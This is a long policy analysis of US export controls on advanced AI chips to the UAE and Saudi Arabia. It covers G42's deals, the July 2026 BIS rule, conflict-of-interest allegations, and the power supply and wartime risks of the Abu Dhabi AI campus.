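Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. In consultation with both governments, the two companies also drew up and signed an agreement that set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used American technology. Chavez notes that the Biden administration supported the partnership.

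The arrangement handed part of the government's monitoring to Microsoft. The company could see things inside G42 that an export official could not, but as an investor and supplier, it would lose money if it reported a serious violation. Even with the agreement, the UAE remained in D:4, and each large order of chips still needed an export license from BIS.

### The May 2025 agreement

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI and a 5 GW data center campus covering 10 square miles. G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies, starting with a 1 GW phase, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE promised to prevent diversion and to work with Washington on know-your-customer checks, in which a data center confirms who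 its clients are. The campus would serve American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, and other cloud providers that the governments approved.

The announcement did not give a number of chips. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report from Senate Banking Democrats, a preliminary agreement allowed 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42. If those were GB300s, which need 2.5 kilowatts each with cooling, each year's chips would need 1.25 GW, and the campus would be full in four years. Each year's chips would have a combined performance of 30 billion TPP, about 38 times the Diffusion Rule's standard country quota.

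The four-fifths share for American companies means that most of the campus would be American capacity on Emirati land. Those companies might have built some of it in the United States if they could have got the power there.

In return, the UAE committed to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East who now advises the network equipment maker Cisco, has said the Gulf states are ready to "reinvest dollar for dollar" in the United States.

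Some Republicans were uneasy about the deal. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, asked for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" and recalled earlier concerns about G42. Fortune (2025) noted that nobody had said whether Chinese companies could train models on the chips remotely.

### Slow approvals

The May agreement was not itself a license, and BIS issued no licenses under it for months. The first reports of approvals came in October 2025. According to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), an American official said the approvals followed concrete Emirati plans to invest an equal amount in the United States, but would not give the value of the chips or the investment.

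Those first licenses reportedly left out G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that the company responded that it had the security procedures to both house and own advanced chips. Ownership was the sensitive point, because American companies could already get licenses for their own data centers. On November 3 Microsoft announced that it would ship Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment there. Trump had said such chips would not leave the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), which also reported Microsoft's announcement.

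G42 received its own approval on November 19, 2025. It covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Saudi company Humain received approval for the same number that day.

At 2.5 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would draw about 88 MW, less than 2% of the campus's planned capacity. Awkwardly for the Trump administration, G42's first approval under the deal covered less than half of the about 84,000 GB300s that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a national operator in one country. However, G42 might never have qualified under that rule, given its history with Huawei.

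Deliveries took longer still. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, but not how many chips it contained. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to disagreements inside the US government, pressure on the UAE to make good on its investment pledges, and continuing concern about China. The delay was useful to American officials, who could keep asking for more as long as G42 needed licenses.

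The UAE joined Pax Silica, a State Department program to secure the AI supply chain, in January 2026. The next month, G42 announced the Common Operating Picture, a system for monitoring the use of its American chips more closely. The system uses cryptography to record the work that runs on a cluster and is supposed to let American officials check in real time that no barred user has access. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, called the system "unprecedented" at a congressional hearing.

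If it works as described, officials would learn much more from it than from a periodic report on where the chips are. But Helberg also called it voluntary, and the UAE Embassy describes it as a pilot. The Senate Democrats objected that a company with past ties to blacklisted Chinese firms was helping to write the standards for its own supervision. An outside audit would address much of that objection.

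### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 and added it to A:5, effective immediately. BIS did not have to invite public comment because US law exempts export control rules from that requirement.

For most goods, the new status works through license exceptions. The most important is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets exporters send certain sensitive goods to trusted countries without an individual license if they meet conditions on certification, notice and record-keeping. In the UAE, it can now cover some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power, but only for recipients that BIS has approved. Some other exceptions opened more widely. For instance, an American company can now ship a drone that falls under missile controls to an Emirati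 defense show for display and take it home afterward without applying for a license.

BIS treated AI chips differently. The move to A:5 would normally have ended their license requirement throughout the UAE, but BIS kept it for that country. According to the law firm Covington, the agency did this for the strongest chips by relying on the worldwide requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule, which it was not enforcing against most other countries. For less powerful controlled chips, it added the UAE to the regulation by name.

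BIS then exempted the recipients on a new list, which the Federal Register sets out:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license? | Other sensitive goods under STA? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
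| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | |
| Anyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | No | No | |

The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) and all the end users are on the list. A dealer who only passes the chips along doesn't have to be on it. G42 can therefore buy chips for its own data center without a license. If it bought them for an Emirati bank to install in the bank's building, the sale would need a license, because the bank is not on the list.

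A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department can review ordinary license applications, but the rule gives it no formal role in this decision. Other controls still apply after approval. Exporters need a license to supply a company with a Chinese parent, or to supply chips that they know will train models for Chinese military intelligence.

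The rule did not make chips license-free for the UAE as a whole, although many reports said it did. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's note, corrects the press on this point, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the country. MGX still has to apply for each license, although Circuit's *U.S. expands UAE access to chips, satellites, military technology* (2026) listed it among the companies that no longer needed them. BIS promised MGX only a favorable review, and made that promise in the explanation that precedes the regulation.

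For the Abu Dhabi campus, though, the mistaken version is nearly accurate. The list includes the company building the campus, G42's campus partners OpenAI and Oracle, and the largest American cloud companies. The rule sets no public limit on the number of chips and leaves out the May 2025 division of them, so it would not stop G42 from taking more than a fifth. The license requirement now mostly affects smaller Emirati buyers, other foreign companies, and American companies that are not on the list. Anthropic is not on the list, but two of its cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, are.

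### The deadline to become American

G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, to "become U.S. companies". If they do not, they must apply to BIS to keep their approval. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean incorporation in the United States, a headquarters there, majority American ownership or some combination of these.

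Incorporating in the United States would be easy and change little. A majority sale would be a much bigger step, since G42 is the UAE's leading AI company and its chairman runs the country's national security. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of the company, according to Just Security. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake or setting up a new company in the United States, TNW reported, citing Bloomberg. G42 declined to comment on the talks. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, but evidently not enough to make it majority American-owned.

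The note attached to the list is stricter than BIS's explanation. It says the two companies' approval expires on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention the companies becoming American. Even a completed sale would therefore seem to require a further step from BIS.

A lapse would hurt G42 more than the campus. The rule covers shipments, so chips already delivered could presumably stay. G42 could apply for licenses, as it did in 2025. OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft could keep importing their own chips without a license, since their approval has no end date. G42 would have trouble financing chips it wants to own, because lenders would be relying on a permission that might not last a year, while the campus will take several years to build.

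In July 2026 Washington gave up the power to approve each of G42's orders, but only for nine months, which helps answer the complaint that it gave up its leverage. It set no deadline for the government agencies or the eight American companies.

### What each side gave

The UAE gained easier access to chips, military goods and satellites. After years of lobbying, it also gained a status that no other Middle Eastern country has, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). American suppliers gained a large customer, and American cloud companies gained a site where they can install chips without asking BIS for permission.

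The UAE's largest contribution to the deal is money. It says it has committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States, with AI at the center, and its trade minister said in July 2026 that the investment was ahead of schedule. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists data centers, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals among the investment's targets. BIS puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, which probably includes pledges as well as completed investments.

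The matching investment in AI infrastructure is most relevant to offshoring, because it could fund an American data center for each one built in the UAE. But money shortens the wait for electricity only if it is spent on new power plants or on-site generation, so the split between spending on buildings and spending on energy matters more than the total. Neither the Federal Register notice nor BIS's announcement gives that split.

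The UAE's second contribution is a set of promises to prevent chip diversion. The UAE has its own export control system and works with a BIS officer stationed in the country. The promises also include the customer checks from May 2025 and G42's monitoring system.

The third is support in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the new status by the UAE's 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign. The agency did not describe that help. Sheikh Tahnoon went directly to the White House about the chips after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. The war also exposed the campus to Iranian attack.

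The timing suggests that the war made a difference. Most of the investment and security commitments dated from 2025, and on their own they had led to slow approvals for limited numbers of chips. BIS removed the limit for G42 four and a half months after the fighting started. But the chip framework was already in place, so the war may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

### The dispute over the return

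Just Security's main criticism of the July rule is that the United States got little in return. It argues that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The Commerce Department's announcement partly supports this, since it says the UAE "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, which were a year old. G42's promise to become American is new and could turn out to be a large concession, but its value depends on a definition that BIS has not given.

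A related objection is that new chips arrive without a license, so BIS cannot attach security and reporting duties to them and punish a breach, as it could with the chips it approved for G42 in November 2025. Outsiders cannot measure how much oversight was lost because the Commerce Department never published the license conditions, although the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to. G42's voluntary monitoring may serve much of the same purpose. But if G42 stops cooperating, BIS would have to find a violation of some other rule or wait until April 2027.

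Critics also feared that Chinese companies would rent the chips remotely, because the license conditions that limited such access had lapsed. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, called the UAE "a back door for China". That was a fair description in July, but BIS's November rule on rentals closed much of the gap on paper.

McGuire's other complaint was that exports to the UAE worsen the chip shortage and slow American AI development. TSMC has warned that it has no quick solution to the shortage, so for now every chip installed in Abu Dhabi is one that another buyer doesn't get. Matching investment doesn't fix this, because it pays for data centers but doesn't increase the supply of chips. The United States loses more if G42 buys a chip that would otherwise have gone straight into a finished data center in Texas than if an American company owns the chip and could not have found power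 for it at home.

Supporters answer that the United States needs more computing power than it can build at home. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States can outscale China only by expanding abroad, mainly in the Gulf. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Business Council Tech Meeting Breaks New Ground on U.S.-U.A.E. AI Acceleration Partnership* summarizes a talk in which Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive who also runs Core42, calls export controls a weak defense at best and prefers "responsible diffusion that builds market share". Both arguments justify purchases by the American companies on the list better than unlimited purchases by G42, unless G42 really does become American.

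### G42's record with China

The most serious allegation against G42 is that it passed technology to Huawei that helped China improve its PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. This comes from a 2022 US intelligence assessment, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration had considered putting the company on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist, but did not.

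The assessment predates G42's break with Huawei, so even if the allegation is true, both sides' accounts of the later period could be true as well. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, the company had cut its Chinese ties. A former CIA operative who had investigated those ties later helped Abu Dhabi meet American security demands, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. His change of role could mean either that G42 reformed or that it hired well.

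The Senate Democrats doubt that G42's break with China was complete, because another Abu Dhabi investment firm took over its Chinese holdings. The transfer left the Emirati state with an interest in China, but the state can own part of ByteDance without giving the company access to restricted chips. The Democrats' report contains no evidence that any of the chips G42 received under the 2025 approval reached a Chinese user.

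Al Kaissi of Core42 rejected the criticism of the July rule, saying that the change would strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary was "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The Commerce Department says the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology helps justify the new status. But a commitment is weaker evidence than a track record, and G42's track record with large numbers of advanced American chips is still short, because the first batch had arrived only by May.

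### The Trump family's cryptocurrency company

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business, for about half a billion dollars. Trump and his sons had launched the business with the family of Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million of the money up front. According to the Senate Democrats, Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

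In a second transaction, World Liberty announced in May 2025 that MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and pay with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer takes in dollars, invests them in safe assets and keeps the interest while people hold the tokens. A 4% return on $2 billion is $80 million a year, and Bloomberg calculated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it. The two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus the same month.

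Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, called the July rule corrupt and objected to both the favorable treatment of MGX and G42's exemption. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Helberg had answered the corruption charge in February, before the rule. He told Congress that the charge assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, which he said was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips.

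Helberg is right that the administration has promoted chip exports to many countries whose leaders hold no stake in a Trump business. G42 also waited ten months after the World Liberty deal for approval of its first 35,000 chips, which would be surprising if the deal had simply bought the policy. The Senate report counts the end of the Diffusion Rule among ten favors to the UAE, but that decision freed about 120 countries from quotas, so including it weakens the report's case.

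But a general wish to export doesn't explain why the UAE got better terms than its neighbors, or why BIS singled out MGX for favorable review. The war is a plausible reason for the better terms, but BIS gave no separate reason in the rule for favoring MGX. Nobody has shown that the payments changed a decision, and no authority has found improper conduct. There is still a conflict of interest, because the president's family earns money from a business partner whose companies need his administration's permission.

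The arrangement is also less secure for anyone building in Abu Dhabi because BIS created the approved list without Congress or public comment, and a later administration could remove it in the same way. Just Security expects the decision to be vulnerable if leadership in Washington changes. Al Otaiba said in October 2026 that the partnership was "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*). However, the campus's later phases will need chips that Nvidia has not yet made, and a different president may write the export rules that apply to them.

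## Abu Dhabi's AI campus: electricity supply and exposure to war

G42 and its American partners plan a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and have so far finished two buildings with room for 200 MW of computers. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary in charge of construction, announced their completion on December 8, 2026, according to TradeArabia's *G42 completes major construction milestones at UAE-US AI Campus* (2026). The two buildings are part of Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project inside the campus. The rest of the campus depends on power plants that the UAE has yet to build and on the course of a war that has already disabled other data centers in the Gulf.

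### What stands on the site

Once a data center is built, engineers test whether its transformers, generators and cooling equipment work together. During this testing, called commissioning, they use electric heaters in place of the computers to run the building at full load, and they cut the grid supply to check whether the batteries and generators take over. Technicians then install, connect and test the racks of chips before customers can run jobs. These stages can overlap, but together they usually take months.

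Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the two Abu Dhabi buildings are entering commissioning and that crews are mobilizing for the next phase. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry that the research group Epoch AI updated on November 18, listed no chips in operation there. The entry names G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

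Reports about the campus use "first phase" to mean either 1 GW or 200 MW. The two governments' announcement of May 2025 used it for 1 GW. A photo caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) describes the first phase as complete, which is true only of the 200 MW.

The buildings are slightly behind schedule. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, still promised the 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026, as planned, The National (2025) reported. By June the target had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Some of the delay may be ordinary construction delay rather than a result of the war. Epoch AI's estimate of December 2026 relies on satellite images from November 2025, before the fighting, and a similar Khazna building in the emirate of Ajman is more than a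 year late.

Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach its full 1 GW in January 2028, which now looks early. It assumed that work on eight more buildings would begin soon after its last image, and that each would take about a year and a half, as the first two did. If Khazna is only now mobilizing, the same pace would put completion in mid-2028 at best.

### How much electricity it would use

Epoch AI counts the 1 GW as power for the computers alone, so cooling comes on top. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a commercial press release, puts the overhead ratio at about 1.18 for modern Emirati designs. With an average draw of 80% of the maximum, the full campus would need:

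energy = 5 GW × 1.18 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 41 TWh a year

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that the UAE used 173 TWh of electricity in 2025. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, by Hundt, Feldman and colleagues at the law firm King & Spalding (2026), cites the figure. It works out to an average of nearly 20 GW, but air conditioning pushes summer demand much higher. If average demand is about 65% of the peak, a plausible ratio for the Gulf, the peak is around 30 GW.

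| Stage | Power for computers | With cooling | Energy per year | Share of 2025 consumption | Share of a 30 GW peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finished buildings | 200 MW | 236 MW | 1.7 TWh | 1% | 0.8% |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 1.18 GW | 8.3 TWh | 5% | 4% |
| Full campus | 5 GW | 5.9 GW | 41 TWh | 24% | 20% |

*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus could use a quarter of current electricity demand, and this estimate therefore holds up. If the 5 GW includes cooling and the site runs at full power all year, it would use 43.8 TWh, which is also 25% of current demand. If cooling is additional to the 5 GW, running at full power all year would raise the share to 30%.

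Wood Mackenzie expects far less, forecasting that all the country's data centers together will use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from about 3 TWh in 2025. At 80% utilization, the extra 3 TWh would run about 430 MW of new facilities, less than half the capacity of Stargate UAE. IT Business Net says the gap exists because the forecast covers ordinary rented server space, which is plausible, but the source has something to sell. Hundt and colleagues also allow for much faster growth, which they think might require more gas turbines.

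Whether the grid can cope depends on peak demand. With an assumed reserve margin of 15%, the UAE would have 34.5 GW of dependable capacity for a 30 GW peak. Stargate UAE would cut the margin to just under 11%, which is tight but probably manageable. The full campus would raise the peak to 35.9 GW, more than the country's dependable capacity. The strain would be greater in Abu Dhabi than in these national figures, because the emirate's own system serves only part of the country.

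### Gas, nuclear and solar power

The UAE's Barakah nuclear plant has four reactors with a combined capacity of 5.6 GW and generates around 40 TWh a year, almost exactly what the full campus would use. But Barakah's output already goes to homes, offices and factories. If the campus bought all of it, the utilities would have to replace that electricity for everyone else, mostly by burning gas.

Solar power with batteries can supply a data center at night. Masdar, the state renewable energy company, and EWEC, the utility that buys Abu Dhabi's power, are building a plant with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. They intend it to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. A 14-hour night at 1 GW takes 14 gigawatt-hours, so the batteries would last until morning, but not through several days of dust. The plant could supply most of Stargate UAE's power. The full campus would need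 six such plants, with about 31 GW of panels in total.

Gas will probably supply much of the rest. In November 2026 investors completed the $2.1 billion financing of Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW gas plant in Abu Dhabi, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026). MEED's *Consortium signs PPA for Taweelah C power plant* (2026) reports that the plant is due to start commercial operation in 2029, so Stargate UAE may have to rely on existing plants and new solar for about a year. A utility in the northern emirates is seeking bids for another 2.6 GW plant, in Ajman, according to MEED's *Clarifications begin for 2.6GW Ajman power plant* (2026). Together the two plants would have nearly enough capacity for the full campus, but other customers' demand is growing too.

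Generating 41 TWh in efficient gas plants would burn about 0.65 billion cubic feet of gas a day, about a third of the roughly 2 billion the UAE receives through an undersea pipeline from Qatar. Most of the UAE's gas comes from its own fields, so its power stations, unlike some elsewhere in Asia, don't depend on tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. But the processing plants and pipelines that supply them are within range of Iranian missiles.

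### Summer heat, cooling and water

The UAE's electricity demand in winter falls to roughly half its summer peak, and many gas plants stand idle. A data center draws about the same power all year, so for most of the year it would use existing capacity. Supply is tightest on summer afternoons, when air conditioners run hardest, and on summer nights, when they keep running after solar panels have stopped producing. Flexible load would help most in those hours.

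Heat also raises the site's consumption. The 1.18 ratio is presumably an annual average, and chillers use more power at 45°C. If the ratio rose to 1.3 on the hottest afternoons, the full campus would draw 6.5 GW instead of 5.9 GW while demand in the rest of the country was also at its peak. Liquid cooling helps because water can leave modern racks well above the outside air temperature, so fans alone can remove much of the heat. Epoch AI lists the campus's cooling method as unknown.

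The cooling method also determines how much water the site needs. Closed systems use almost no water but more power. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If Stargate UAE removed all its heat this way, it would evaporate about 29,000 cubic meters a day. The full campus would evaporate about 144,000, roughly a quarter of the output of Mirfa 2, a large new desalination plant in Abu Dhabi. Desalinating 29,000 cubic meters a day takes only about 4 MW. The water supply would be vulnerable in a war, however, because desalination plants stand on the coast and are hard to hide.

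### What the attacks did

On March 1, 2026, in the first days of the war, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Fortune (2026) reported that AWS confirmed drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a drone landing near a facility in Bahrain had damaged it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut power to the equipment, and water used to fight fires caused further damage in some places. Tom's Hardware, citing the Uptime Institute, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

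AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that back one another up. The strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once. Copying a system to a second zone is a standard precaution against a fire or a power cut, but TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that it failed here because the backups went down too. Customers lost rented servers (EC2), file storage (S3), databases (DynamoDB and RDS) and a service that runs their code on demand (Lambda).

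Six months later, on September 15, AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Customers lost any data they had stored only at those sites. AWS was still trying to restore the other two UAE sites. In March it had reported damage at only one Bahrain facility. Just Security reported that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain data centers again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, so later attacks may explain why AWS lost the whole Bahrain region.

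Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The damage is confirmed, but the Guards are the only source for the motive. In April Iran's armed forces also released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes damage at the Amazon sites but only a threat against the campus. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

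An attack would affect AI training differently from ordinary cloud services. A company can copy a half-trained model to another continent every few hours, so it would lose little work if the site went down, though it would still lose the chips. The first 200 MW, which Epoch AI estimates at $7.6 billion, is all in two buildings next to an air base. Thick walls would not protect the substations and power lines outside. As war approached, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warned that Iran and its allies could target both data centers and the energy infrastructure that supplies them. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* also identified the undersea cables off Yemen as a risk. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

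The war has also delayed building materials. Steel, transformers and chillers mostly come by sea, though chips are light and valuable enough to come by air. The war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for more than 100 days, according to Arab News' *Strait of Hormuz reopens* (2026). The strait had reopened by early July, but Iran soon attacked more ships, and the United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports on July 15. At the end of August, mediators were again trying to restore normal traffic, according to Arab News' *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Just Security describes late shipments, more expensive materials and air strikes that disrupted Gulf ports, and concludes that the war has almost certainly slowed construction at the campus.

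### A dispersed campus and the price of protection

Emirati officials began reviewing the campus soon after the first attacks. Four people told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the UAE instead of one site. Officials are considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The redesign also includes interceptors against drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. All the sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under "continuous review".

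Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from any one strike. It would also divide the load among several connections to the grid, although each would need its own substations and lines. Gigawatt sites would still be large enough for most training, but many sites of 100 or 200 MW would be better suited to inference. Building underground would give only partial protection, because the equipment that releases the heat must stay on the surface.

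Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so an owner has to buy separate cover or bear the risk. An article in Just Security cites a model of data center costs, built by two of its authors, that assumes an annual war premium of 0.5% of the capital cost, a six-month delay, and a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

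The 0.5% premium is an assumption, and insurers may charge more or less. At that rate, insuring Stargate UAE would cost about $190 million a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. That would cancel more than half of what the site saves by buying Gulf rather than American electricity.

The delay probably matters more. According to the same model, connecting a 100 MW data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. This lead of about two months is far smaller than the one Energy Connects claims for the Gulf, and a six-month delay would turn it into a four-month lag. But a developer who wants a gigawatt from the US grid may wait much longer than two years, so the Gulf could still be faster for the largest sites.

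### Whether the war has ended the Gulf's appeal

Gulf states had long presented themselves to investors as safe havens, and Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for them. Just Security expects large cloud companies to hesitate to build new sites in the region. It also expects skilled workers to be harder to attract, which would hurt the UAE more than most countries because only about 15% of its AI specialists were educated there.

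But building has continued. Khazna finished its two buildings and is preparing for more. Saudi and Singaporean companies joined the financing of Taweelah C nine months into the war, though they are protected from much of the risk because a state utility will buy the plant's power. In December, Centix Global AI signed a framework agreement for a 200 MW AI campus in the inland city of Al-Ain, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026). AWS, which has lost more than any other company named in these reports, told customers that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update in the coming months.

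Some of this activity is weak evidence of continued demand. The two buildings were already half built when the war began, and finishing them made more sense than abandoning them. The Emirati government wants an AI industry for its own reasons and can accept risks that a private lender would refuse. A framework agreement commits its signatories to little. So far the war seems to have made building in the Gulf slower and more expensive without driving builders away.

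The next 800 MW of Stargate UAE will be a better test of whether investors will accept the risk of war. Epoch AI saw no clear sign of work on those buildings in November 2025, so whoever pays for them and their chips will know what happened to Amazon's data centers.

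## Saudi Arabia: chip approvals without a change of export status

Saudi Arabia has been receiving advanced American AI chips since December 2025, although every shipment still needs a license from BIS. The kingdom is in the missile-technology group D:4, where the UAE was until July 2026, and it has no list of companies that can import chips without applying for a license. These restrictions have had little effect so far. Humain, the main Saudi buyer, will probably end 2026 running fewer chips than its license allows, and the license will limit it only if next year's construction goes to plan.

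### Humain and its partners

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centers, run a cloud and develop AI models. The state oil company Aramco holds 49% of Humain, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), a post on an investment blog. Humain wants to have 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) compares these targets with the official total for all Saudi data centers, which was 467 MW in early 2026.

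Humain has announced a deal with almost every large American chip company. Nvidia projected up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD signed a $10 billion agreement for another 500 MW and Qualcomm signed an agreement for 200 MW. In November 2025, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced a joint venture that would build up to 1 GW by 2030, with a first phase of 100 MW and operations starting in 2026 (AMD, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI agreed to develop a site of more than 500 MW with Humain, and Amazon Web Services agreed to run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. Humain also plans a 1.5 GW campus with the Saudi developer DataVolt at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast.

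These deals add up to more than 4 GW, over twice the target for 2030, but the total is meaningless because the same megawatts can appear twice. Some deals are for chips and others are for the buildings that house them. The first 18,000 Nvidia chips, for example, were also supposed to be xAI's first cluster.

Only part of this would be offshoring. xAI would use its Saudi site to train its Grok models, work it would otherwise do in the United States. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce, one of the first customers of Humain's own cloud, uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

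### What the license allows

In October 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The approval came on November 19, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. Like G42, Humain could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which would draw about 88 MW with cooling.

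The approval was part of a wider bargain. Bloomberg's *US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain* (2025) reported that under a planned AI accord with Riyadh, Washington would be inclined to approve exports of a negotiated volume of chips. The kingdom would have an understanding about future licenses, but BIS would still have to issue them, and it could delay or refuse the next one if it was unhappy with how Humain had used the last.

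Like G42's, the approval came with security and reporting conditions that the U.S. Department of Commerce did not publish. The department said that BIS would monitor compliance continuously and "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials had not settled all the details when they announced the approval. The Middle East Institute complained that the time between approval and delivery was undefined, which matters because newer models surpass AI chips within a year or two, making a late shipment worth less.

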